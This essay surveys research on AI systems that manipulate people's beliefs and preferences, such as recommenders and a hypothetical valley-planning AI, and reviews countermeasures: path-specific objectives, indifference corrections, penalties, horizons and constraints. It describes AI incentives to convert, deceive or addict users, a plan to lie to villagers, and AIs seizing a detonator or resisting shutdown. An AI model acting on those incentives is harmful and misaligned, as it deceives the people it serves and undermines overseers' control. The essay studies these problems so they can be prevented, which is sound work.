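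Designers can't observe what would have happened without the AI, so they have to estimate it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Ideally, they would have used the preferences people develop when they can see and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so they used the preferences people would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. They trained a model on records of which items users saw and chose, then used it to predict how users' preferences would shift under a recommender that nobody had deployed yet.

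Carroll and colleagues tested recommenders on simulated users who became more predictable if their preferences moved into certain regions, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. They compared recommenders that plan ahead, using reinforcement learning, with recommenders that consider only the next step, and trained each kind in two ways. The ordinary version maximised engagement as judged by users' current preferences. The penalised version gave equal weight to engagement as judged by current preferences, by initial preferences and by the preferences users would have developed if shown random items.

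| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary recommender that planned ahead did best when judged by the preferences users came to have, but its choices had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this and also reduced current engagement by about 30%. The paper calls that reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The ordinary recommender that considered only the next step shifted users in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon didn't prevent influence.

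In practice, designers would have to rely on the model's estimates of people's preferences. When the researchers did so, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the ordinary one, although the model overestimated the ordinary recommender's sum as 8.91 instead of 6.33.

Carroll and colleagues chose the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they expect that capturing people's beliefs about the world might take much more, and more varied, data. Random choice is also a poor baseline outside recommender systems. Picking films at random may be a fair stand-in for having no recommender, but an assistant that answered the villagers' questions about the river at random would lead them to believe many things they would never have believed without it.

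### Cutting the path through people's beliefs

Both objectives change whose values are used to judge an outcome, but people's beliefs also affect which outcomes the AI can bring about. Suppose some of the forty blockade the road to the barrier site. The barrier scores 66 and an untouched river 64 by everyone's original values, so the AI could still gain by weakening the belief behind the blockade.

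Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a method that removes both kinds of gain. They divide the state of the world into a robust part and a *delicate* part. A delicate state has two properties:

- It is *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it.
- It is *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

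Their example is a person's political beliefs. A state can be subtle because nobody can say which of its values are better, or because it would be unethical to write such a ranking into a machine. Religious belief seems to be subtle for both reasons. A state can also be subtle for legal reasons, as when the law forbids a trader from deliberately moving a market price.

An AI has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could get a different utility from that of its best policy by also setting that variable independently. Researchers can check for this with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For a single decision, the diagram allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the AI's action, through that variable, to its utility. In the valley, three kinds of path lead from action to score:

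1. action → river → score
2. action → beliefs → score
3. action → river → beliefs → score

The forty's beliefs lie on the last two, so the AI can have an incentive to control them.

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen paths. If *Z* is the delicate state and *ā* is some default action, the AI looks for the action *a* that maximises

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*_*ā*)],

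where *Z*_*ā* is the delicate state that would have followed the default action. The AI works out what *a* does to the river, but imputes to people the beliefs they would have had if it had done *ā*. The score still depends on those beliefs. But nothing the AI does can change the beliefs it uses in the calculation, so every path through them is gone.

Suppose the default is to leave the river and the villagers alone, and that the forty would then keep their belief. When the AI considers converting them and building the dam, it evaluates the plan as if they still held the old belief and gets 60 a year. When it considers persuading the protesters to change their minds, it assumes they still hold the belief that led to the blockade, so the blockade stays up in its calculation. It also gains nothing by building the dam and waiting ten years for the belief to die out, because the method cuts the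 causal arrow from the river to people's beliefs as well as the one from the AI's action.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate *Z*_*ā*. Designers can simulate what would happen under a default policy that they trust, which is the most principled way. They can use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops. Or they can assume that the state will not change, which works if they expect little change. Several older proposals are special cases of these methods. Counterfactual learning is a case of the first, and freezing a model of someone's preferences is a case of the third.

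In a toy example of how such an AI behaves, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point, because the ice cream will have melted. The short path is worth 10, but a man is standing on it, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and scores 10. The path-specific agent calculates as though he will stay where he is, so it takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a path-specific agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed him in by accident and then used the clear path, which raised its average score to 1.43.

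The method can avoid lock-in because the AI can start from people's new beliefs at its next decision. If the forty give up their belief for their own reasons, the AI can then build the dam. But it will do the same if it caused the change by accident. If seven of the forty lose their belief after chatting to the AI about other things, the AI will build the dam even though it had no reason to plan this, and the other 33 will lose their compromise.

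### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built to study hidden incentives. It had 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. At each step, a neural network chose articles for a sample of users and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful ones. The researchers ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each.

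They treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender shouldn't try to change people's tastes but may get them to return by serving them well. To decide which networks to copy, they scored each network as though users' preferences had developed without it. They tried all three ways of estimating those preferences.

All three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the simulated default policy did marginally better than the other two. None appreciably changed user loyalty or meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. Krueger and his co-authors had proposed moving the networks between environments instead, so that none would benefit from the users it had changed. In this experiment, swapping environments slowed the drift at first but eventually made the networks more accurate,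 and preferences then drifted further.

Users' preferences also drifted under the path-specific objectives, but more slowly. They drifted somewhat even when a network recommended articles at random, because these users always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster, whatever its incentives. The experiment therefore supports the narrow claim that removing the incentive removes some of the drift. The amount removed among real readers would depend on how their tastes respond to what they read, which the researchers had to assume.

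### What happens to a whole valley's beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to have bad side effects. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. An example can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no good way to prove that one is stable. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences.

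This is less reassuring when a single AI talks to everyone, because it may influence them all in the same direction. Even an AI with no incentive to convert anyone could cause the slow weekly drift that made the dam the better option within two years.

The drift need not be random, either. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. A recommender would choose it only because it is interesting. Suppose the villagers give the best ratings to flood forecasts that explain the river by snowmelt and rainfall. The AI writes more of them, and each one leads the villagers to attribute a little less to the spirits. The ratings would be just as good if nobody's beliefs ever changed, so there is no incentive to change beliefs for a path-specific objective to remove.

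Such an AI also has no reason to avoid the damage. Suppose the barrier could go in two places, and the one beside the shrine scores a tenth of a point higher but would slowly end the religion. The AI scores both sites as if everyone still held the old beliefs, so only the tenth of a point affects its choice, and it builds beside the shrine.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses its recommender simulation to argue that many real settings don't appear to be stable, so its definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. An AI with a path-specific objective can therefore still have an influence incentive, even though it has no instrumental control incentive over anyone's beliefs. A believer needs the narrower definition, instrumental control, to judge whether the AI is trying to convert her, but she needs the broader one to judge whether her grandchildren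 will believe in the spirits.

With a group, the designers must also decide whose beliefs to treat as delicate. They might choose only the beliefs of the forty, to protect the minority. The AI could then convert the sixty to belief in the spirits, leave the river alone and score 100. To prevent this, the designers would have to treat the beliefs of all hundred people as delicate.

The designers must also decide which beliefs to mark as delicate. Suppose the AI could warn the village about a coming flood, which would work by changing what people believe. If every belief is delicate, the AI calculates as though people would remain unaware of the flood and stay in their houses, so it calculates no benefit from warning them. The designers must therefore leave beliefs about floods out of the delicate state and keep beliefs about spirits in. But some of the forty may think that the spirits send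 the floods, and for them the two are a single belief. Farquhar and colleagues list both difficulties among the method's open problems: real situations don't come divided into variables, and choosing what counts as delicate is an ethical decision.

Even with the variables settled, designers can't in general measure the quantity the objective depends on. Suppose they dammed fifty of a hundred valleys at random. In the dammed valleys, they could see how satisfied people are after ten years beside a dam. In the others, they could see what people believe after ten years without one. But the objective depends on how satisfied people would be after ten years beside a dam if they still believed what they would have believed without it, and no valley contains such people. The problem arises because the river lies both on a path that the objective keeps and on one that it cuts. Farquhar and colleagues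 point out that, for this reason, experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step.

Designers can work around this with extra assumptions or a simulator. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the AI's action, but it can still lead to bad decisions. If a simulator wrongly predicted that seven of the forty people were about to lose their belief anyway, the AI would build the dam at once. It would have no incentive to convert anyone, but the forty would lose their compromise because of the forecasting error.

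The method also ignores what people would learn from the dam itself. Suppose the forty opposed it only because they feared for the fish, and the fish would thrive. Within a few years, the forty would see this and be glad of the dam. But the AI calculates as if they would fear for the fish as long as the dam stands, because that is what they would have believed without it. It therefore scores the dam at 60 a year and builds the barrier instead. The AI could get the better result by first showing the forty the evidence about the fish, but if their beliefs about fish are delicate, its score gives it no reason to.

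## Removing the gain from a change of belief

An AI that calculates with beliefs people no longer hold can give them a barrier when they would be happier with a dam. A second family of methods avoids this by keeping people's current values in the score and trying to ensure that the AI gains nothing from any change in them.

### Measuring satisfaction against what is achievable

One way to remove the gain from a change of belief is to change the scale on which satisfaction counts, since the values that an AI prefers people to hold depend on that scale. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong first hoped to use this dependence as a test for manipulation. If the AI left people's values alone, they would end up with the same values whatever scale the designers chose, whereas a manipulative AI would steer them towards different values under different scales. The test might catch an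 AI that turns people into fanatics for one goal, but it would miss one that turns them into yes-men, because people who agree to whatever the AI suggests would suit it under many scales.

A better partial remedy is to scale each person's score so that the best outcome achievable under their own world model counts as 1. Suppose the AI served only the forty, and they believed that the spirits also wanted a melted glacier back. Nobody can restore the glacier, so without scaling the forty are at most half satisfied and the AI scores at most 20 out of 40. It could score 40 by persuading them that the spirits don't mind about the glacier. With scaling, leaving the river alone already scores 40, so the AI gains nothing by persuading them. For one person, or for a group that agrees, no world model is easier to satisfy than any other, because the best achievable outcome always gets the full score.

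A group can reach the maximum score only if a single option is best for everybody, so the gain from agreement remains. In the valley, everyone's favourite option already scores 1, so the new scale changes nothing, and converting the forty still raises the score from 66 to 100.

Scaling can even increase the gain. On the old scale, the dam scored 80 if the forty lost their belief but stayed fond of the river. If the dam was still the best they could get, they would count as fully satisfied on the new scale, and the total would be 100.

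The scale also needs a zero. Economists often give each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, and call the sum of the results *relative utilitarianism*. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives one reason for doing this, which is that nobody can then outweigh everyone else by reporting enormous utilities. In the valley, it stretches the scale of the sixty, whose worst option originally scored 0.4:

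| Option | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 1.0 | 0 | 60 |
| No dam | 0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Low barrier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 54 |

The AI now builds the dam without converting anybody, and could still gain 40 points a year by converting the forty.

This result depends on which options are listed. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that scaling from 0 to 1 is sensitive to adding or removing options that are worse than some other option for everybody. Suppose the AI could also drain the river, which everyone rates at 0. Draining the river becomes the worst option for the sixty, so their other ratings go back to 1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the AI builds the barrier after all, which gives the forty their compromise.

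An AI with this kind of score could also gain by frightening people. Suppose it persuades the forty that draining the river would bring a curse ten times as far below their best outcome as the dam is. On the new scale, the dam gives each of them 0.9, and its total is 96. The forty still think the dam harms the spirits, and the AI never intended to drain the river.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a paper on how to weigh moral theories against each other, describes other scales. One sets the gap between the best policy and the average policy to 1. Another gives everyone's utilities the same variance, or spread across the policies. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equal variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. If the three original options count equally, both scales favour building the dam at once,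 and converting the forty still produces a gain under both. Bargaining over what to build would need less agreement about the world, but it combines people's wishes without using a fixed scale for each person.

### Compensating the AI for the change

The other approach leaves the scale alone and cancels whatever the AI gains from a change of belief. This idea began in work on keeping control of an AI. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined guarding against a treacherous AI with explosives and a person holding the detonator. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so he proposed making it indifferent to whether the explosives went off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the related problem of an AI that resists being shut down or having its preferences changed.

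*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates compensation with the example of a robot at a concert venue. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, then work at the bar, where it gets a point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Half the customers are old enough, and appearance is a correct guide to this two thirds of the time. Humans check 1% of customers, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find. It can expect about 0.50 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

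To prevent this, the designers give the robot one reward for its work at the door and another for its work at the bar, with a *corrective reward* when it moves between them. If *R* is the old reward and *R*′ the new one, the corrective reward is

*C* = V\*(*R*) − V(*R*′).

Here V\*(*R*) is the most the robot could have expected from that point on under the old reward, and V(*R*′) is what it now expects under the new one. When the robot adds *C* to its expected reward from the bar, the V(*R*′) terms cancel and leave V\*(*R*), so the robot gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an AI with this correction follows the best policy for *R* before the change and the best policy for *R*′ afterwards.

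Their paper concerns changes to an AI's reward, not to people's beliefs. But if an AI's reward is people's current satisfaction, converting people changes its reward, so the same correction can apply to the valley. The AI earns 100 a year from the dam in the converted valley, and the correction subtracts 34, leaving the 66 it would have earned from the barrier.

| Ten-year plan | Without the correction | With the correction |
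|---|---|---|
| Barrier throughout | 660 | 660 |
| One year of converting, then the dam | 950 | 644 |
| Three years of converting, then the dam | 850 | 612 |

Each year of converting costs the AI 16 points, and it never earns them back, however long the horizon.

The correction also avoids lock-in, because it is the same whatever the AI builds afterwards and so doesn't affect which option is best. If the forty give up their belief for their own reasons, the AI earns 100 − 34 = 66 for the dam and 70 − 34 = 36 for the barrier, so it builds the dam.

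However, the AI plans as though people's present beliefs will last. Even if it knows the forty will stop believing next year, it will build the barrier this year and replace it with a dam next year.

### Estimating the score without the change

Like the natural-shifts objective, the correction depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If that estimate is 70 instead of 66, the AI gains 4 points in each year after a conversion, and a one-year conversion gives it a net gain over a horizon of at least six years. If the estimate is too low, the AI has a reason to keep people as they are.

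Crediting the AI with an average score can also leave it with a gain from converting people. Suppose the barrier turns out well half the time, scoring 80 a year, and badly half the time, scoring 52. After a conversion, the designers credit the AI with its average score in cases where it converts nobody. The AI can then convert the forty only when the barrier turns out badly. Every case without a conversion now scores 80, so the AI also gets 80 after a conversion, instead of the 52 it would have earned without converting them.

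*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) describes this trick with a lottery ticket. People will choose one of two goals for an AI, and the AI arranges for them to choose the first only if its ticket wins. The first goal then always appears to go well, and when the ticket loses and people choose the second, the AI gets the same high score as compensation. Armstrong's solution is to judge each case by the goal people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action. In the valley, this means comparing a conversion with what would have happened in the same valley with the same bad barrier.

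Even if the estimate is correct, the AI has no reason to protect the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the AI would not expect to gain or lose anything by deleting it. They suggest making the correction more stable by cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward. But if the AI in the valley kept 1% of what it earned after a conversion, it would get 67 a year instead of 66. A one-year conversion would then be worthwhile again if the AI planned at least 18 years ahead.

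### What an indifferent AI lets happen

Compensation also cancels the gain from good changes. If the forty's only objection to the dam were a mistaken fear for the fish, the AI's reward would still be only 66 a year after correcting it, so the AI would not explain the facts if doing so lost it even one point. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Full compensation would leave such a system with no incentive to do its job. Designers could exempt beliefs about fish, but they would need a way to distinguish correcting people's beliefs from converting them.

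Compensation also removes the AI's losses from bad changes. If the AI's careless remarks turned the two groups against each other, and the best option then scored only 55, compensation would bring the AI's score back up to 66. Designers could cancel gains without repaying losses, but the AI would then have a reason to prevent any change that might make people harder to satisfy, even one those people had good reason to make.

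For the same reason, the AI would not protect the forty from anyone else. If a construction company ran its own campaign against belief in the spirits, the AI would earn 66 a year whether or not the campaign succeeded, so it would have no reason to help the company or to warn the forty.

Compensation can also fail when there are several AIs. *Indifference multiple changes multiple agents* describes two self-driving cars training for a race on a track with patches of ice. The real race will have no ice, so when a car skids in training, humans brake it remotely and compensate it so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. A car with a 40% chance of winning then learns to force its rival onto the ice, because the humans will brake the rival and the first car will be certain to win. The rival has no reason to resist, since its compensation equals the 0.6 reward it expected.

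The same could happen if the sixty and the forty each had their own AI, and each AI received compensation only when its own people changed. The sixty's AI earns 42 points a year from the barrier and would earn 60 from the dam. It would gain 18 points a year by converting the forty, and no correction would apply because the sixty's beliefs would not have changed. The forty's AI would have no reason to defend them, since it would still earn 24 points a year.

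The post's solution is to correct every agent's reward when any agent's reward changes. In the race, the car that forced its rival onto the ice would lose 0.6. In the valley, the sixty's AI would lose 18 points a year. This requires estimating the reward every AI would otherwise have received. A commenter points out that an AI that arrives later could disrupt the arrangement.

### Comparing satisfaction before and after

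All these calculations assume that a point of satisfaction means the same thing before and after a conversion. A debate about *Heroin model*, a more formal version of the earlier forced-heroin example, shows why this matters. At first, the AI is over 90% sure that heroin is bad for the person. But it also assumes that people act rationally on fixed preferences, so when it learns how the person would behave with and without heroin, only a compound preference fits that behavior: "if I have been given heroin, I strongly want it; otherwise, I would mildly prefer to avoid it". The AI assigns 2 points to satisfying the first part and 1 point to satisfying the second, so it forces heroin on the person.

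A commenter on *Heroin model* objected that the person's behaviour doesn't support those scores. The person doesn't decide whether the AI gives them heroin, so they would behave the same whether their preference was "if the AI gives heroin, *U*₁; otherwise *U*₂" or "if the AI gives heroin, *U*₁ − 1000; otherwise *U*₂". But the AI might force heroin on them in the first case and would not in the second. Its choice therefore depends on what it assumed beforehand, and the model doesn't show that an AI will look for preferences that are easy to satisfy.

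The same objection applies to the valley's numbers. Each of the forty could have the compound preference "if I believe in the spirits, protect the river; otherwise, build the dam". The example gives a converted villager a score of 1 for the dam. If we subtracted 0.85 from a converted villager's score for every outcome, they would still prefer the dam and act the same way. But the converted valley would score 100 − 40 × 0.85 = 66, and conversion would gain the AI nothing. Compensation takes off the same 34 points, so it amounts to choosing a different scale for people after they change.

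The incentive remains despite the objection, because a real system's training has to use some scale. If a thumbs-up from a converted villager counts as much as a thumbs-up from a believer, the AI gains from conversion whether or not the two are comparable. But the objection does make it harder to predict which beliefs the AI would favour. The commenter notes that addicts might want twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, which would make them harder to satisfy. An AI that took desperate seeking as a sign of high reward might give them heroin anyway. In the valley, a similar AI might favour whichever belief made people most fervent, even if the AI could never give them what they wanted.

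The post's author replied that heroin was only a first step. Once the person was addicted, the AI could offer more heroin to get them to agree that they had whatever preference was convenient. The commenter doubted that a precise version of the argument would work, because the problem of subtracting 1000 would return.

The commenter also suggested setting the scale by whether people try to bring about the change or prevent it. If they do neither, the AI should treat the two branches as equally good and have no reason to influence which one occurs. If the forty try to avoid the campaign against the spirits, the AI should count conversion as a loss. This would protect the forty better than compensation does, since the AI would have a reason to warn them about the construction company. But this method works only if people know what is happening. People who never notice their beliefs drifting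 will do nothing to stop it, and the AI would conclude that they don't mind.

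## Restricting influence directly

Designers can also limit what the AI may do to people's beliefs, even if changing them would still raise its score. The mildest limit is a short time horizon, which stops the AI from planning far enough ahead to benefit. Stricter limits penalize the AI for changing people, forbid it to change them, or allow only plans that people would accept whatever they came to believe.

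### Short horizons

Some researchers recommend keeping AI systems short-sighted so that influence doesn't pay, while others have found cases in which a one-step horizon makes it pay. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reconciles these views by separating three effects of a shorter horizon:

1. The AI has fewer kinds of influence available. It can't discover in training what a three-year campaign achieves if its horizon is two years.
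2. Influence has less time to repay its cost, which is the reverse of the theorem that influence pays over a long enough horizon.
3. Long-term harm drops out of the calculation. If influence raises the score now and lowers it later, the AI may stop counting before the loss arrives.

The third effect is the dangerous one. In the paper's example, a recommender can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. With a one-step horizon, the recommender picks clickbait whenever the user still trusts its recommendations. With a longer horizon, it avoids clickbait until the last step, when no later rewards are at stake. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a recommender that plans further ahead might also learn to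 addict its users.

In the valley example, a one-year horizon prevents conversion only because a year of converting scores 50 and the barrier scores 66. Suppose the AI could also give talks on the natural history of the river, and these weakened the belief in spirits but were entertaining enough for the year to score 67. An AI with a one-year horizon would give the talks, because they score higher than the barrier within that year.

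Something like clickbait could happen in the valley. Suppose the AI could falsely tell the forty that the spirits had approved the dam. The score would be 99 in the first year, but then the forty would find out, and their distrust would keep the score at 54 every year after that.

| Years the AI looks ahead | Lie at once | Barrier, then lie in the last year | Three years of converting, then the dam |
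|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| 2 | 153 | 165 | 100 |
| 5 | 315 | 363 | 350 |
| 6 | 369 | 429 | 450 |

The AI lies if its horizon is one year and converts the forty if its horizon is six years or more. For horizons in between, its best plan is to build the barrier and lie only in the last year. If it makes a new plan every year, it never reaches that last year, so it never lies and the forty keep their compromise. But if converting them took one year instead of three, only a horizon of exactly two years would protect them. To choose a safe horizon, designers would have to know how soon people discover lies and how fast they change their minds. The paper also constructs a case in which influence benefits the AI only when the horizon is odd.

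A short horizon can also block useful projects. If building the barrier disrupted the valley so much that the first year scored 60, the barrier would outscore an untouched river only over a horizon of four years or more. A one-year conversion would also produce a net gain over that horizon.

It may be unclear how far ahead a system looks. A recommender that chooses one video at a time can still base each choice on the predicted length of the user's whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Each time the company retrains it on new data, the recommender takes better account of what happens later in the session. The paper shows that if the predictions become accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning ahead. In practice, accurate predictions are hard to get, and users keep changing. Still, an AI that chose each day's messages by the valley's predicted satisfaction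 over ten years would have something close to a ten-year horizon.

### Penalties for shifting people

A penalty can work over any horizon, but designers need to predict how people will change. Carroll and colleagues, whose penalised recommender did better by users' original preferences, made these predictions in three steps:

1. A neural network takes in the lists of items that a user has seen and the choices they made. It outputs probabilities for what the user will prefer next.
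2. An assumed rule for how people choose turns those probabilities into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match users' real choices, so nobody has to observe the preferences themselves.
3. To try out a new recommender, the researchers let it offer a list, draw a choice from the model's prediction, add both to the user's history and repeat.

The predictions stayed close to the best possible ones even when the researchers gave the model a somewhat mistaken rule for how people choose.

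Carroll and colleagues don't define a bad shift in preferences. They name some changes that they trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and penalise departures from those. In the experiment, these were no change at all and the change under random items. The size of a departure is the sum, over all steps, of

engagement judged by the preferences the user came to have − engagement judged by the safe preferences.

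The method can penalise harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

In the simulation, users started with similar preferences. The ordinary recommender that planned ahead drove those preferences towards a single point, while the preferences of users who saw random items stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained both recommenders entirely on predicted users. The penalised recommender then scored 15.52 on the sum of the three engagement measures, judged by users' true preferences, and the ordinary one scored 3.36. The model had predicted 7.17 for the ordinary one, about twice its true score, but a company that relied on the model would still have chosen the penalised one.

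The same penalty would not protect the forty. Suppose they would keep their belief without the AI, and the AI's score gives equal weight to the three standards:

| Each year | By current values | By original values | By the values people would have had | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 66 | 66 | 66 | 198 |
| Dam after conversion | 100 | 60 | 60 | 220 |

A year of converting people lowers the score by 48 points and each later year raises it by 22, so a one-year conversion raises the total score over any period of four years or more. The penalty is too small to prevent this because it measures how badly a plan serves people's earlier values, and by those values the dam is only 6 points worse than the barrier. To remove the gain, designers would have to give the two protective standards together at least 5⅔ times the weight of current values.

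Carroll and colleagues note that other measures of distance could replace theirs. Here, a penalty of one point a year for each person converted would be enough to remove the AI's incentive to convert people, because it gains at most 0.85 points a year on average from each convert. But the penalty could also discourage honest answers.

### Forbidding any change

If the gain from influence is larger than the designers expected, the AI will accept the penalty. A constraint doesn't have this weakness. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers one that limits the AI to policies for which

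P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₕ₋₁ | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₕ₋₁ | inaction).

The AI must let people's cognitive states develop with exactly the probabilities they would have had if it had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks the one with the highest real-time score. It therefore always serves values that people actually hold, whereas under the natural-shifts objective it could build a dam for unbelievers who don't exist.

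The constraint allows the barrier only if it changes nobody's beliefs, which is unlikely. Some of the forty may see that the spirits take no revenge and begin to doubt. Others may blame the barrier for the next bad harvest and believe more firmly. If building it makes even one believer 1% more likely to lose the belief, the equation no longer holds. The AI then has to leave the river alone, which scores 64 points a year instead of 66.

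The equation also has a loophole. The AI could build the barrier and tell the doubters stories about the spirits until each of them was exactly as likely to believe as before. This plan satisfies the equation and scores higher than inaction if the storytelling takes little effort, so a rule against influence would give the AI a reason to influence people. Getting the balance exactly right would be hard, but it would be easier if designers relaxed the equation to allow small differences.

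In most of the paper's examples, the constraint permits only inaction. For instance, Diana's AI trainer never nudges her to exercise, and she stays tired.

### Plans that every set of values accepts

Another proposal in the paper allows influence if it makes things better by every standard that people might come to have. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

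EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction).

Here EU_θ is the policy's expected total reward if a person in state θ judged it throughout. Each possible self compares the policy with inaction on its own scale, so designers don't need to know whether a point of reward means the same before and after the person changes.

In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could encourage either career, and whichever one Taylor took up would come to seem the better choice. But Taylor while undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so encouraging either career passes the test.

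Inaction always passes too, so the paper adds a second condition. Under *ParetoUD*, the AI must choose a passing policy, and no other passing policy may be better for one self without being worse for another. This rules out leaving Taylor stuck. It doesn't settle which career to encourage, although that choice determines what kind of person Taylor becomes. The paper suggests that methods for sharing gains fairly between people might help with the choice.

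The test can be extended to the valley by treating everyone's beliefs together as one state. Suppose the AI could turn the whole valley against the belief in spirits or convert everybody to it. Inaction means leaving the river alone:

| Plan | Judged by the present population | If nobody believed | If everybody believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Barrier | 66 | 70 | 60 |
| River left alone | 64 | 40 | 100 |

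The dam fails when judged by people's present values. The barrier passes that test, but it fails because a valley full of believers would rather have the river untouched. That leaves only inaction, which gives the valley 64 a year.

The barrier scores below an untouched river once there are 43 believers, which is far fewer than the whole valley. If the AI could persuade just three more people to believe, the test would forbid the barrier, even if the AI had no intention of persuading anyone.

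More varied world models make the test stricter, because each new set of values adds a condition. A plan must do at least as well as inaction by the values of every possible population, and a valley with ten religions has more possible populations than a valley with two. Designers could also apply the test to each villager instead of to the total. The barrier would then fail the test even if nobody's beliefs could change, since each of the forty prefers an untouched river.

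This caution doesn't always favour the minority. Suppose a dam already stands, so inaction means keeping it. Replacing it with the barrier would raise the score from 60 to 66 by present values. But if there were no believers in the valley, the dam would score 100 and the barrier 70, so the AI would have to keep the dam. The forty believers would lose their compromise because the AI could, in theory, persuade them not to want one.

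The paper admits that the test is very conservative. It suggests that if only inaction passes, people should ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

### What an operator would have to measure

All four restrictions depend on facts about the whole population, and the stricter ones depend on facts that are harder to find out:

| Restriction | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Short horizon | How long after an action its effects can still raise the AI's score, including through retraining |
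| Penalty | What people value now, and what they would value under the safe shifts |
| No change in beliefs | How everyone's beliefs develop over time, with the AI and without it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values the AI could bring about, and how people with those values would judge each plan |

Carroll and colleagues tested their penalty only on simulated users, but some studies of real people have measured the kinds of change that a penalty would need to detect. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that their answer still represented their preferences. This suggests some preferences are fairly stable, although seeing an old answer may encourage people to stand by it. The figure also doesn't show what they would have preferred without AI.

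A control group helps with that problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers counted how often the AI used manipulative cues, and separately measured how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with a control group. An operator would need both measures, because an AI can change beliefs without using any cue an auditor would recognise.

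Longer studies are also possible. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions with AI that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. An operator could vary how much the AI talks about the spirits and see whether people's belief in them changes with the amount.

Operators also have to notice when an AI stops people from changing. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to estimate how hard it was for readers to change their preferences. Among readers who did change, changing became harder over the period. But the ratings alone can't show whether Amazon's recommendations were the cause, and Rystrøm stresses that it is difficult to design a measure like this that works across different settings.

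The valley is too small for the AI's operator to rely on an experiment there. Losing seven of the valley's forty believers would be enough for the dam to be built. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 33%, an experiment would need about 740 people with the AI and 740 without it. It would need even more because neighbours influence one another. The operator would therefore have to pool data from many valleys and assume that people in them react alike.

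Asking people about their beliefs can also change those beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* cites decades of research showing that people's stated preferences depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. A believer who is asked every month how sure she is about the spirits may become less sure. The operator could survey the control group equally often to keep the comparison fair, but any doubt the surveys cause would then affect both groups.

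### Rewarding diversity

Rewarding the AI for keeping beliefs diverse could give it a reason to manage what people believe, as could a score based on people's initial values.

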